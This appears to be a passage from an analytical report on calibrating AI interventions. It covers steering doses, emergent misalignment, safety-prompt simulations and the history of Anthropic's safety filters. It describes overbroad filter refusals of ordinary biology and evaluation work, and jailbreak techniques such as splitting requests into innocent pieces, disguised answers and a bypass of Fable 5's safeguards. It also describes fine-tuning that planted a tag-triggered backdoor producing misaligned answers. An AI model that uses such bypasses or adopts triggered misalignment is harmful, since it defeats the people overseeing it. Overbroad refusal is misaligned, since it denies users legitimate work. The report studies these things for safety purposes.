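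Average scores are noisy, so a higher dose sometimes gets a lower score by chance. Isotonic regression removes these reversals by fitting the closest curve that never falls. Suppose the scores at T = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 are 5, 18, 15, 42 and 66. Because the score drops from 18 to 15, the method replaces both numbers with their average, 16.5. Straight lines join the fitted points, and the researcher then inverts the curve, which means finding the dose that matches a given score. A score of 40 is 92% of the way from 16.5 to 42, so the matching dose is 92% of the way from 0.5 to 0.75, or about T = 0.73.

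Jin and colleagues used this procedure to request scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 for every trait, then measured what the models produced on the ten unseen questions. For sycophancy in Qwen, the four requests gave averages of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. Across all seven traits:

| Model | Targets within reach, of 28 | Average error on new questions | Targets within reach and coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
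| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 | 6.1 points | 19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 6.2 points | 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14 | 4.7 points | 13 |

The errors cover only the targets that the calibration curve could reach, so Gemma's low figure covers only half of its targets. Some targets were too high. Llama's calibration curve for evil, for example, stayed below 60. Others were too low, because T cannot go below zero and the tool can only add a trait. Steering could not reach any of the four hallucination targets on Gemma, although it raised the score to about 95, so Gemma's unsteered answers to these questions must already have scored above 80.

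Ten questions are also few for fitting a curve. Targeting a hallucination score of 20 in Llama produced a score of 38 on the new questions. For three of the traits, Jin and colleagues chose the strongest effect that kept average coherence at 75 or more on the calibration questions. On the test questions, average coherence fell below 75 for two of the three traits in Llama and one in Qwen. The upper limit of a therapeutic window can therefore change with the questions.

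The fitted curves confirm that the effect of a raw dose depends on the model and the steering network. A sycophancy score of 40 required T = 0.38 in Llama, 1.11 in Qwen and 0.30 in Gemma. After further training of Qwen's steering network, the dose for a score of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87. Jin and colleagues measured a new curve before using the retrained network, and a developer who updates a model would have to do the same for any steering setting carried over from the old version.

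This kind of calibration doesn't require the retrained network. An ordinary fixed vector, calibrated for three traits on the same model, reached 9 of 12 targets with an average error of 8.2 points. The retrained network reached 11, with an average error of 6.2 points.

### Where the best dose lies

A target score is useful for an experiment, but a developer usually wants to fix a fault and needs to know when to stop. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) studied one such fault: language models often state high confidence in wrong answers. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B factual questions and then, in a separate step, asked each model how sure it was from 0 to 99.

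To find a direction for overconfidence, researchers took questions that a model had answered wrongly but confidently, and compared its activity after its own answer with its activity after they substituted the right one. They kept the cases where the substitution lowered the model's confidence and averaged the differences in activity. They then subtracted a fraction λ of that average from ten components of the model only while it was stating its confidence, so its answers could not change.

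The table shows two measures of error on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 factual questions. Lower is better for both. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

| λ | Qwen: calibration error | Qwen: Brier score | Llama: calibration error | Llama: Brier score |
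|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.492 | 0.430 | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| 0.3 | 0.245 | 0.193 | 0.338 | 0.287 |
| 0.4 | 0.166 | 0.148 | 0.196 | 0.189 |
| 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| 0.6 | 0.145 | 0.146 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| 0.7 | 0.167 | 0.166 | 0.027 | 0.163 |
| 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.031 | 0.163 |

Calibration error is lowest at a strength (λ) of 0.5 for Qwen and 0.6 for Llama. The best strength fell in this range in four of the six combinations of model and question set. One reason it varies so little may be that λ is scaled to each model. A value of 1 would remove the whole average difference found in that model, so 0.5 removes half of it.

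The best steering strength also depends on the measure. For Llama, going from 0.5 to 0.6 cut the calibration error by two thirds but made the Brier score worse. A model that gets a fifth of its questions right and reports 20% confidence in every answer has no calibration error, but its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, and its Brier score is 0.16. Llama's figures suggest that stronger steering moved it toward this pattern. A developer who tracked only calibration error would have chosen 0.6 and missed the worse Brier score.

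The benefit also varied by subject. At its best, steering removed 78 to 97% of the calibration error on PopQA, but on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, it removed only about 33% for Qwen and 57% for Llama.

### Side effects on other behaviours

Zhao and colleagues kept side effects small by steering only one narrow step. Most steering acts on every token, and *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* reported widespread side effects from steering of that kind. For each of 67 behaviours, its researchers found the range of strengths over which a model still wrote normal text. At each of five strengths in that range, they generated four answers to each of 96 prompts, which ranged from coding problems to borderline-harmful requests. Another model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. The experiment used about 128,000 answers for each of three models.

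The researchers fitted a straight line for every pair of behaviours, relating the strength of steering on the first to the score on the second. Each slope is one entry in a table called the cross-effect matrix. Between a third and a half of the pairs tested showed a reliable effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each behaviour steered. A typical side effect moved the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points across the usable steering range, while steering in random directions moved it by about 0.007. The number of side effects varied widely between behaviours. In Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model, steering towards initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent affected 9.

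Much of this comes from a single axis, running from terse answers to elaborate ones, that accounts for about 64% of the variation in the matrix. Steering towards thoroughness therefore also brings more explanation, more initiative and fewer short replies. A developer who steers for a little more initiative would probably get longer answers too.

The straight lines fitted well, with only minor bends. This is consistent with the rise and fall seen elsewhere, because the researchers had already excluded the strengths at which the text broke down. If the wanted effect and the side effect both rise in a straight line, halving the strength halves both, so calibrating the strength can't improve the ratio between them.

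The usual quick check for side effects is to measure the angle between two steering vectors and treat a small angle as a warning, but it works badly. The angle is the same whichever behaviour is steered, yet in 18 to 26% of the pairs where each behaviour affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The best version of the check explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. The angle to a model's refusal direction, a common safety test, did not predict the effect on refusals.

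The researchers' own forecast uses only ordinary answers, with no steered text. From these answers they learned a map W, which predicts activations at a later layer from those at the steered layer, and a probe r for each behaviour, which predicts the behaviour's score from the later activations. Wv estimates how steering along v changes the later activations, and the dot product of Wv and r gives the predicted side effect, which is a rise or fall in the behaviour's score.

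Among the tenth of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the forecast got the direction right 68 to 78% of the time. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50 to 58% of the time. The forecast was weaker on size. Its ranking of side effects correlated with the measured ranking at 0.27 to 0.39, whereas two halves of the measurements correlated with each other at about 0.8 to 0.9. A simple list of the behaviours that tend to change no matter what the researcher steers was better at identifying the largest effects. The forecast can help a developer decide what to test first, but its most confident directions are wrong too often for it to replace testing.

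### Steering compared with a written instruction

Many of these side effects might be worth accepting if steering did something that a sentence in the system prompt could not. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 15 measures. They tried to make the models express up to 500 concepts. For each method with an adjustable strength, they plotted how well the model expressed the concept against the average of 11 kinds of damage, including lost fluency, wrong answers in mathematics and changes in refusals.

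Methods with stronger effects generally did more damage. The strongest activation-steering methods expressed the concept more strongly than a good prompt, which was a short instruction that another language model had written for each concept. All the steering methods that did so also did more damage overall than the prompt, though some did less on individual measures.

The next table gives part of the comparison, for Gemma-2-2B. Both scores run from 0 to 2, and every figure is a change from the unmodified model.

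| Method | Gain in the concept, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, four other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Fixed vector (difference of averages) | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Learned vector with varying strength (A-PSR) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Learned network (FLAS) | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

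The fixed vector, the simplest use of h' = h + λv, had a third of the prompt's effect and reduced relevance more than twice as much. Jin and colleagues based their own steering network on FLAS but didn't compare it with prompting. They gave their version extra training on the seven traits, so its side effects may differ from those in the table.

Side effects were worse in languages other than English. Of the 13 methods compared, 11 lost more relevance in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish than in English, often while expressing the concept just as strongly. A dose calibrated in English may therefore keep its benefit in Korean but cause more damage than is acceptable.

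The result doesn't count against every use of steering. The comparison gives all eleven kinds of damage equal weight, but a developer might care far more about refusals than about grammar. At low strengths, some steering improved unrelated measures. Reversing the vector removed the improvement or turned it into a decline, so the improvement came from the vector's direction and not from slightly disturbing the model. Developers can also adjust the strength of steering continuously, which they can't do with a written instruction.

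### Fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can have side effects on subjects far removed from the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for ordinary code and receives code with an undisclosed security flaw. On eight selected questions about other subjects, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The researchers called this spread from a narrow task to broad misbehaviour emergent misalignment.

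A control experiment showed that insecure code alone doesn't cause the effect. When the user in the training examples asked for flawed code to use in a security class, the effect disappeared, although the code was just as insecure. The effect depended on the answers deceiving someone, so a developer who counted only the flawed programs in a training set would not have measured its cause.

In another variant, the training examples contained insecure code when the request included a short tag and secure code otherwise. The resulting model gave misaligned answers less than 0.1% of the time without the tag and about half the time with it. A tester who didn't know the tag would rarely see a misaligned answer, however many questions they asked.

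Betley and colleagues also trained a model on only 500 distinct examples, repeating them so that the total amount of training stayed the same. This model was less misaligned than the one trained on more distinct examples, so the variety of the data seems to have contributed to the misalignment, along with the quantity.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on different proportions of correct and incorrect answers. Misalignment appeared only when the incorrect share reached a certain level, which ranged from a quarter to three quarters depending on the subject. This looks much more like a threshold than the linear effects found for steering. A model could therefore show no misalignment at a 10% share and still become misaligned at 50%. An internal feature linked to villainous characters began to increase at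 lower shares than misalignment did, so a developer who monitored it might get an earlier warning.

Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code brought its rate of misaligned answers back to zero on the test questions. This was far fewer than the 6,000 examples that had caused the problem. The tests could not rule out misbehaviour that appears only in response to a trigger.

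Yang and colleagues (2026) also varied the amount of training data, up to 144 examples for each concept. With only a few examples, the simple difference of averages kept much of its effect, while LoRA and the strongest steering methods needed many more examples to approach their full effect. Adding data did not always increase the effect. The number of examples is therefore a poor guide to the strength of trained interventions unless the method stays the same.

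### Safety instructions as a dose

In these cases, the harm comes from bad data or too strong an adjustment. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) makes the more radical claim that safety measures can themselves cause harm. Iatrogenesis is the medical term for harm caused by treatment. Fukui is a forensic psychiatrist who treats sexual offenders, some of whom learn to talk convincingly about remorse without changing their behaviour. Fukui argues that instructing AI agents to be safe can produce a similar gap between what they say and what they do, and regards such harmful effects as inherent in any attempt to impose safe behaviour from outside.

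The evidence comes from 1,584 simulations. In each, ten agents run by a language model share a residential facility under an authority figure, and over 15 turns the events escalate from friction to sexual coercion, punishment and enforced silence. Some agents receive about 200 tokens of instructions to refuse harmful activity and protect vulnerable people. In the first study, the dose was the number of agents with these instructions: 0, 2, 5, 8 or 10. Fukui ran the simulation 15 times in English and 15 times in Japanese at each dose.

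The outcome is an index built from keyword counts. One count covers remarks marked as private thoughts, another covers sexual content and the last covers protective language. Writing z for the number of standard deviations above or below average, the two indices are:

collective pathology = z(private thoughts) + z(sexual content) − z(protective language)

dissociation = z(private thoughts) + z(protective language) − z(sexual content)

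The average collective pathology scores were:

| Agents with safety instructions | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | +1.27 | −0.52 |
| 2 of 10 | +0.32 | −0.34 |
| 5 of 10 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| 8 of 10 | −0.39 | +0.25 |
| 10 of 10 | −1.22 | +1.00 |

In English, pathology fell as more agents were instructed, and the first two instructed agents brought the largest improvement. Only the Japanese results show harm rising with the number of instructed agents. In a second study of 16 languages, the instructions reduced pathology in eight, while in each of the other eight it either rose or showed no clear change. In a further test with three model families, the English benefit appeared in all three, but the Japanese harm depended on the model. This index therefore doesn't show a harm common to all languages.

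The broader claim rests on the dissociation index, which counts protective language as a symptom and rose in 15 of the 16 languages. If the instructions worked exactly as intended, protective language might rise by one standard deviation and sexual content fall by one, while private thoughts stayed the same. Collective pathology would then fall by two points and dissociation would rise by two. This happens because the two indices always sum to twice the score for private thoughts, so unless private thoughts decline, any improvement on the first index appears as harm on the second. Fukui uses the dissociation index because protective talk can replace protective action, but keyword counts cannot distinguish talk from action.

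Simpler measures from the same simulations suggest the opposite. At the turn that enforces silence, Japanese agents refused 52% of the time with no instructions and 74% when all ten agents had them. At the turn with forced intimacy, fully instructed Japanese groups refused 74% of the time, compared with 37% for English groups. Fukui replies that the Japanese refusals were appeals to group harmony that named no offender, and about 89% of protective remarks in Japanese took that form, compared with 41% in English. But the Japanese share was 89% with or without the instructions, so the instructions did not cause it.

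Fukui suggests that instructing only some of the agents may be enough in languages like English but gives no protection in languages like Japanese. The data are too sparse to settle the claim about languages like Japanese. Going from no instructed agents to two raised the Japanese score by 0.18, with a standard error of roughly 0.7, so the true effect could easily be beneficial. The largest change came between eight and ten instructed agents. Fukui did not register the first study in advance, and none of the hypotheses from its pilot held up.

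Fukui's companion paper, also titled *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026), varied the instructions given to groups of four agents. One version had no system prompt, one had a standard safety prompt, and one added six ethical principles and a demand that the agents check every output against them. Collective pathology did not change consistently across the versions. Dissociation was highest with the heaviest version, but Fukui devised the dissociation index only after seeing the results. The paper's figures don't clearly support its description of this pattern as a threshold at the heaviest version, since in three of the four conditions dissociation had already risen by 1.5 points or more with the standard prompt.

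The 16-language paper also has design problems. It says in one place that agents received the safety instructions in English whatever language they were speaking, and in another that the instructions were translated. If the first is right, the Japanese groups had mixed-language prompts and the English groups did not, which could explain some of the difference between them. The paper also says the first study scaled scores separately within each condition. In that case, every average in the earlier table would be zero, so the real calculation must have been different.

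A narrower conclusion, that the same safety instructions can work differently in Japanese and English, is still plausible. Yang and colleagues also found language-dependent side effects, using quite different methods. Testing an intervention only in English may therefore miss its effects on people who use the system in other languages.

### From model scores to people

All these experiments measure only text. When Jin and colleagues produce a sycophancy score of 60, one model has given another model's replies an average rating of 60, and they state that they draw no conclusions about human subjects. To learn how sycophancy affects people, researchers need a second dose-response curve that relates the score to its effect on them. That effect might barely change until the score reaches 70 and then rise steeply, or it might rise steeply only in lonely people. Measuring this curve requires trials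 with people, in which researchers can use steering vectors to set the doses, as one later trial did.

A prompt that improves a model's accuracy on one task may not produce answers that readers prefer on another. Vaidyanathan and colleagues raised models' accuracy at sorting discharge notes by 3 to 11 percentage points by telling them to act as the medical specialist suited to each case. A surgeon in training and a medical student then compared one model's answers to patients' questions, without knowing which prompt had produced them. They preferred the answers written with no assigned role by 41 judgments to 23. They commented that the specialist role made the model more focused but also led it to invent authority. The comparison had only two raters and 38 cases, and the tasks differed, but the accuracy figures alone did not reveal this problem.

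The experiments also fix how much text each question receives. Jin and colleagues capped answers at 256 tokens (under 200 words) and asked no follow-up questions. Outside the laboratory, people decide how long to talk, and the dose may affect that decision. Suppose one version of a chatbot scores 40 for sycophancy and another scores 60, and people spend twice as long with the second because they enjoy it. If exposure is roughly the score multiplied by the time, the second group receives three times as much sycophancy as the first, although the second version's laboratory score is only 50% higher.

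## Case histories of safety filters

Safety filters on live products have to deal with both attackers and customers, who are absent from laboratory experiments on dose. Anthropic has published enough about its filters for outsiders to follow several changes in their strength. Most of the figures come from the company, which benefits if customers believe that its models are safe and that its filters seldom block requests.

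### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a classifier's score is an accurate estimate of p, the probability that the content is harmful. Let H be the cost of letting a harmful request through, and C the cost of blocking a harmless one. Allowing the request has an expected cost of pH, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Blocking is the better choice when pH is larger than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

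p > C / (C + H)

If H is 10,000 times C, the developer should block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. Almost all requests just above that threshold are harmless, but blocking them is still the right decision at this ratio. Anthropic's safety margin follows this reasoning.

A fallback makes C smaller, which justifies a stricter filter. H depends on whether the information is available elsewhere, because withholding it prevents little harm if any search engine will supply it.

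Nobody can reliably estimate H for a biological weapon, and a classifier's raw scores may not be accurate probabilities. A developer can instead decide what share of ordinary requests it is willing to refuse and set the threshold to match. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set several of Anthropic's classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations.

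### Constitutional Classifiers and the two-stage cascade

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced a method for training safety filters. Researchers write a constitution, a list of rules about which content is allowed and which is not. They then use Claude to generate many example requests and answers for each category, translate some of them, and rewrite others in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. One classifier trained on these examples screens requests, and another screens answers.

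Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the first prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power. A revised version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing use by 23.7%. The increase in refusals comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals and could be due to chance.

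Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system for a week. It held for five days, but over the last two days four people got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Later testing found that attackers could break a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces or have the model disguise its answer. Both tricks worked because the classifiers judged requests and answers separately. Cunningham and colleagues replaced these classifiers with an exchange classifier, which processes each answer together with its request. Testers found serious vulnerabilities about half as often, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run.

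A two-stage cascade reduced the computation needed. A lightweight classifier screens everything and passes whatever looks suspicious to a more accurate one, which makes the decision. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little computing time and the user never notices it, so developers can make that stage very sensitive without refusing more people.

In the first version of the cascade, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. The total was about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything. The final version replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula that scores activations the model has already produced and takes almost no compute to run. The probe passed on 5.5% of traffic, which reduced the total to about 0.055. This is about an eighth of 0.43, consistent with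 the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

The cascade can't catch a harmful request that the first stage misses. If the stages independently catch 99.5% and 99% of harmful requests, together they catch about 98.5%. For requests that reach the second stage, the final system averages the two stages' scores, which helps because the probe and the larger classifier tend to make different mistakes.

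The paper compares four designs:

| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts by testers | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

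The final design's 0.05% refusal rate was measured while it ran in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic for a month, starting December 1, 2025. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls this an 87% drop from the 0.38% rate of 2025. But the same paper's version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, so the new architecture can't explain most of that drop. A developer can reach almost any refusal rate by moving the threshold, so the rate means little without the share of harmful requests caught at that threshold.

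Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design and found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. At the older design's rate, they would have expected to find 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time. This is suggestive evidence that the final design is harder to break, but the evidence that it costs less to run is overwhelming. Paid testing programmes can also miss what the best attackers can do. Experts outside the programme used automated tools and a great deal of effort to find universal jailbreaks for the cascade without the probe.

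### Why most blocks are mistakes

Even an excellent filter is usually wrong when it blocks a request, because harmful requests are so rare. For example, a service might receive 100 million requests, of which 100 are harmful (both numbers are invented). If its filter blocks 50,000 requests (0.05%), including 99 of the 100 harmful ones, only about 0.2% of its blocks are correct. The other 49,901 are false positives, even though the filter lets through more than 99.9% of harmless requests.

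Now suppose that 10,000 of the requests are harmful. The filter still catches 99% of them and makes 50,000 blocks in all, so nearly 20% of its blocks are correct. The filter is about as accurate as before, but the service's users have changed. A low share of correct blocks is therefore weak evidence of a bad filter, and a developer can't compare that share across products whose users differ.

A filter that catches 99% of attacks offers less protection against someone who keeps trying. If every rewording had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within 69 attempts. Anthropic has suggested investigating users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers, which would make each failed attempt a possible warning.

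### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company gave, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security organisations. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the staff working on the filters, which covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). Outside testers working for rewards found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief early test.

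Even with the wide safety margin, Anthropic's average fallback rate was below 5% of sessions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that outside evaluators saw fallbacks or refusals more often in their tests. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, and nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions in testing by Vals AI. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after launch, though it soon stopped doing so.

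The filters also made the model harder to evaluate. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and at 56% when refusals counted as failures. Anthropic required 30 days' retention of all traffic, partly to find new jailbreaks and false positives, but this reduced outside testing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because it would have had to hand over its secret questions.

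Anthropic estimated that its hidden safeguard against helping to develop advanced language models would affect 0.03% of traffic, and disclosed it in one paragraph of a 319-page document. Researchers noticed it within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported on June 10 that the company had apologised and would make the safeguard visible. The company also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the safeguard's classifiers.

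### The export-control order

The US government's June 12 order led Anthropic to suspend both models. The government issued the order after learning of a report describing how Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic argues that the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. In its tests, weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. In the threshold formula, this means H was small because the help was already available. Anthropic is defending its own product, however, and the government had only days to judge whether the bypass could be extended to something worse. Anthropic also says that the government's Center for AI Standards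 and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more.

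The company also promised government testers earlier access to future models and their safeguards, so that they could look for such weaknesses before release.

### How Anthropic narrowed the filters

The biology filter was the first to become much narrower. It was broad at first because useful and dangerous work in biology often overlap. The blood pressure drug captopril, for example, came from research on toxic components of snake venom. The retrained classifier, released on August 7, cut biology fallbacks by 85%.

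Before retraining the classifier, the staff rewrote its constitution to describe benign uses in more detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. Suppose, for example, that the old rules restricted any question about how a virus enters cells. The new rules might allow an explanation for a student but restrict advice on making the virus enter cells more easily. Training examples of both kinds teach the classifier to distinguish requests it used to score similarly, whereas only loosening the threshold would have let both through.

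After the update, Fable 5 could help people interpret laboratory results or understand symptoms. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, which by then was Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but when it published the 85% figure, it did not report what share of such requests either version caught.

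Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users. The biology figure is probably the August improvement counted again, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's biology safeguards.

Part of the change in cybersecurity came from a new policy. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable form of a program, as Opus 5 already did. It still blocks searches of compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to have. If the Amazon researchers were working from source code, then by September any user could get most of what their bypass had obtained in June.

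The System Card counts a blocked request as a false positive only if it is one that "the classifier is not intended to block". A harmless request inside the safety margin may not count, because Anthropic meant to block it. A user who wants to know how often the filter will interrupt legitimate work needs a figure that includes these requests too.

Version 5.2 came out on November 9. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that early testing showed about 55% fewer blocks than with 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If the successive reductions applied to the same users, biology fallbacks would now be at about 9% of their launch rate (0.15 × 0.6), and cybersecurity blocks at about 16% of their rate before 5.1 (0.4 × 0.4). These estimates are rough because Anthropic measured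 the reductions at different times and on different groups. Some biologists may also have stopped asking Fable about biology, which would reduce fallbacks without any improvement in the filter.

Most biology research and high-risk security work remain blocked. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a different solution for people who do such work: organisations can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. A single threshold has to suit both a vaccine laboratory and an anonymous user. A developer that checks who its users are can set a looser filter for a group in which harmful requests should be rarer and false positives do more damage.

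### Launching early or waiting

Anthropic chose to release Fable 5 with a very broad filter and narrow it later. The company says that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Starting cautiously meant starting with a strict filter, whereas in a drug trial it means starting with a low dose.

Launching before the improved biology filter was ready is easy to defend on access alone. If the launch had waited for that filter until August 7, biologists would have got useful help from the new model on the same day, and they could use Opus 4.8 until then in either case. Programmers and most other users would have lost about two months with the better model, minus the time it was suspended. Developers also learn from real traffic which harmless requests their tests missed, so the improved filter might have taken longer to build without the earlier launch.

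The argument for waiting is that attackers can use jailbreaks to get harmful help past a model's filters from the day it is released. The UK AI Security Institute also had only a brief window to test the filters, and waiting would have given it more time. Whether the early launch was worthwhile depends on how much dangerous help people obtained in those two months, and nobody outside the company can estimate that from the published figures.

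A broad launch also creates pressure to loosen the filter, because blocked customers complain at once while people who obtain dangerous help have every reason to keep quiet. Axios quoted the founder of an AI company whose users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Goldman noted that, just over a week before the launch, Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Customers' satisfaction with the new settings is therefore poor evidence that those settings are safe, though none of this shows that the company loosened the filters too far.

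A developer could reduce this pressure by deciding before launch what evidence would justify each loosening, such as a minimum catch rate on attacks the filter's designers have never seen. Outsiders could then check whether the developer had followed its own rule.

### What a falling fallback rate leaves unknown

Suppose the invented service with 100 million requests retrains its filter and cuts blocks by 55%, from 50,000 to 22,500. The new filter might still catch 99 of the 100 harmful requests, or only 50. The difference is 49 blocks, about 0.2% of the new total, which would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. The fallback rate mostly measures how the filter treats harmless requests, because almost all requests are harmless.

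Reading a random sample of the allowed requests wouldn't help much. With 50 harmful requests among nearly 100 million, a team that read 100,000 would have about a 5% chance of finding any. Waiting for visible damage is worse, since a biological attack might take months to prepare and investigators might never connect it to a chatbot.

Developers can learn more by running the filter on requests they already know to be harmful. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" its test of harmful cybersecurity requests, meaning that they reach the top score. The test therefore can't show whether a later version is better, and it covers only the kinds of attack its designers thought to include. Anthropic also says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of 5.1. That may be true, but the 55% drop in blocks isn't evidence for or against it.

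A second detector can find some of what the first one misses. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic has run since June. After each answer, software adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess whether the conversation is harmful and how urgently a person should review it. On Fable 5, the system flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

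Those percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count harm that both classifiers miss. At the invented service, a 1% false-positive rate would flag about a million conversations if each request were a separate conversation, far too many for people to read without the priority scores. The assessments only flag conversations for review and don't block anything, as Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports.

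Zhang and colleagues report that the system revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, so some harm was getting past Anthropic's other checks in the same months that fallbacks were declining. That harm may have been a kind the cybersecurity and biology filters were never meant to stop. Without a count by type and date, nobody can tell whether narrowing those filters made it more common.

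### A severity scale for bypasses

The dispute over the Amazon report showed that companies and governments had no shared way to judge how serious a bypass is. When it brought Fable 5 back, Anthropic proposed a scale, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a bypass on four criteria:

| Criterion | A low score | A high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Even experts work significantly faster |
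| Breadth | Works for a narrow task | Works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of use in an attack | Needs skill and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Needs specialist knowledge to find | Already public |

ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026) describes a severity scale for jailbreaks that runs from CJS-0, for informational findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe class as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It has also set up a programme for researchers to submit bypasses for review. By September it was using the scale in its own reports, and said it had found no evidence of a critical bypass in Fable 5.1.

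The first criterion makes a rating depend on the date. IT Brief New Zealand describes Anthropic's example of a software flaw that would have been very valuable to an attacker before its public disclosure. Finding it now would count as no gain, because ordinary scanners and existing models can do it. Rating bypasses this way makes sense when deciding which to fix first. But if every company measures its model against the others, ratings can fall as all the models become more dangerous, even though a successful attack does as much damage as before.

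The Amazon bypass would score low on capability gain if Anthropic's account of it is accurate. The scale might have given the company and the government a common vocabulary in June, but they could still have disagreed about the score, and the government had no obligation to accept Anthropic's. An independent body could settle at least the first criterion by testing the bypass on several companies' models.

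The scale is an early attempt at a shared protocol for deciding how urgently to respond when someone gets past a filter. It sets no limit on false positives from that response, so the classifier Anthropic trained after the Amazon report would meet the same standard whether it interrupted one debugging session in a thousand or one in ten.

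## Case histories of model updates

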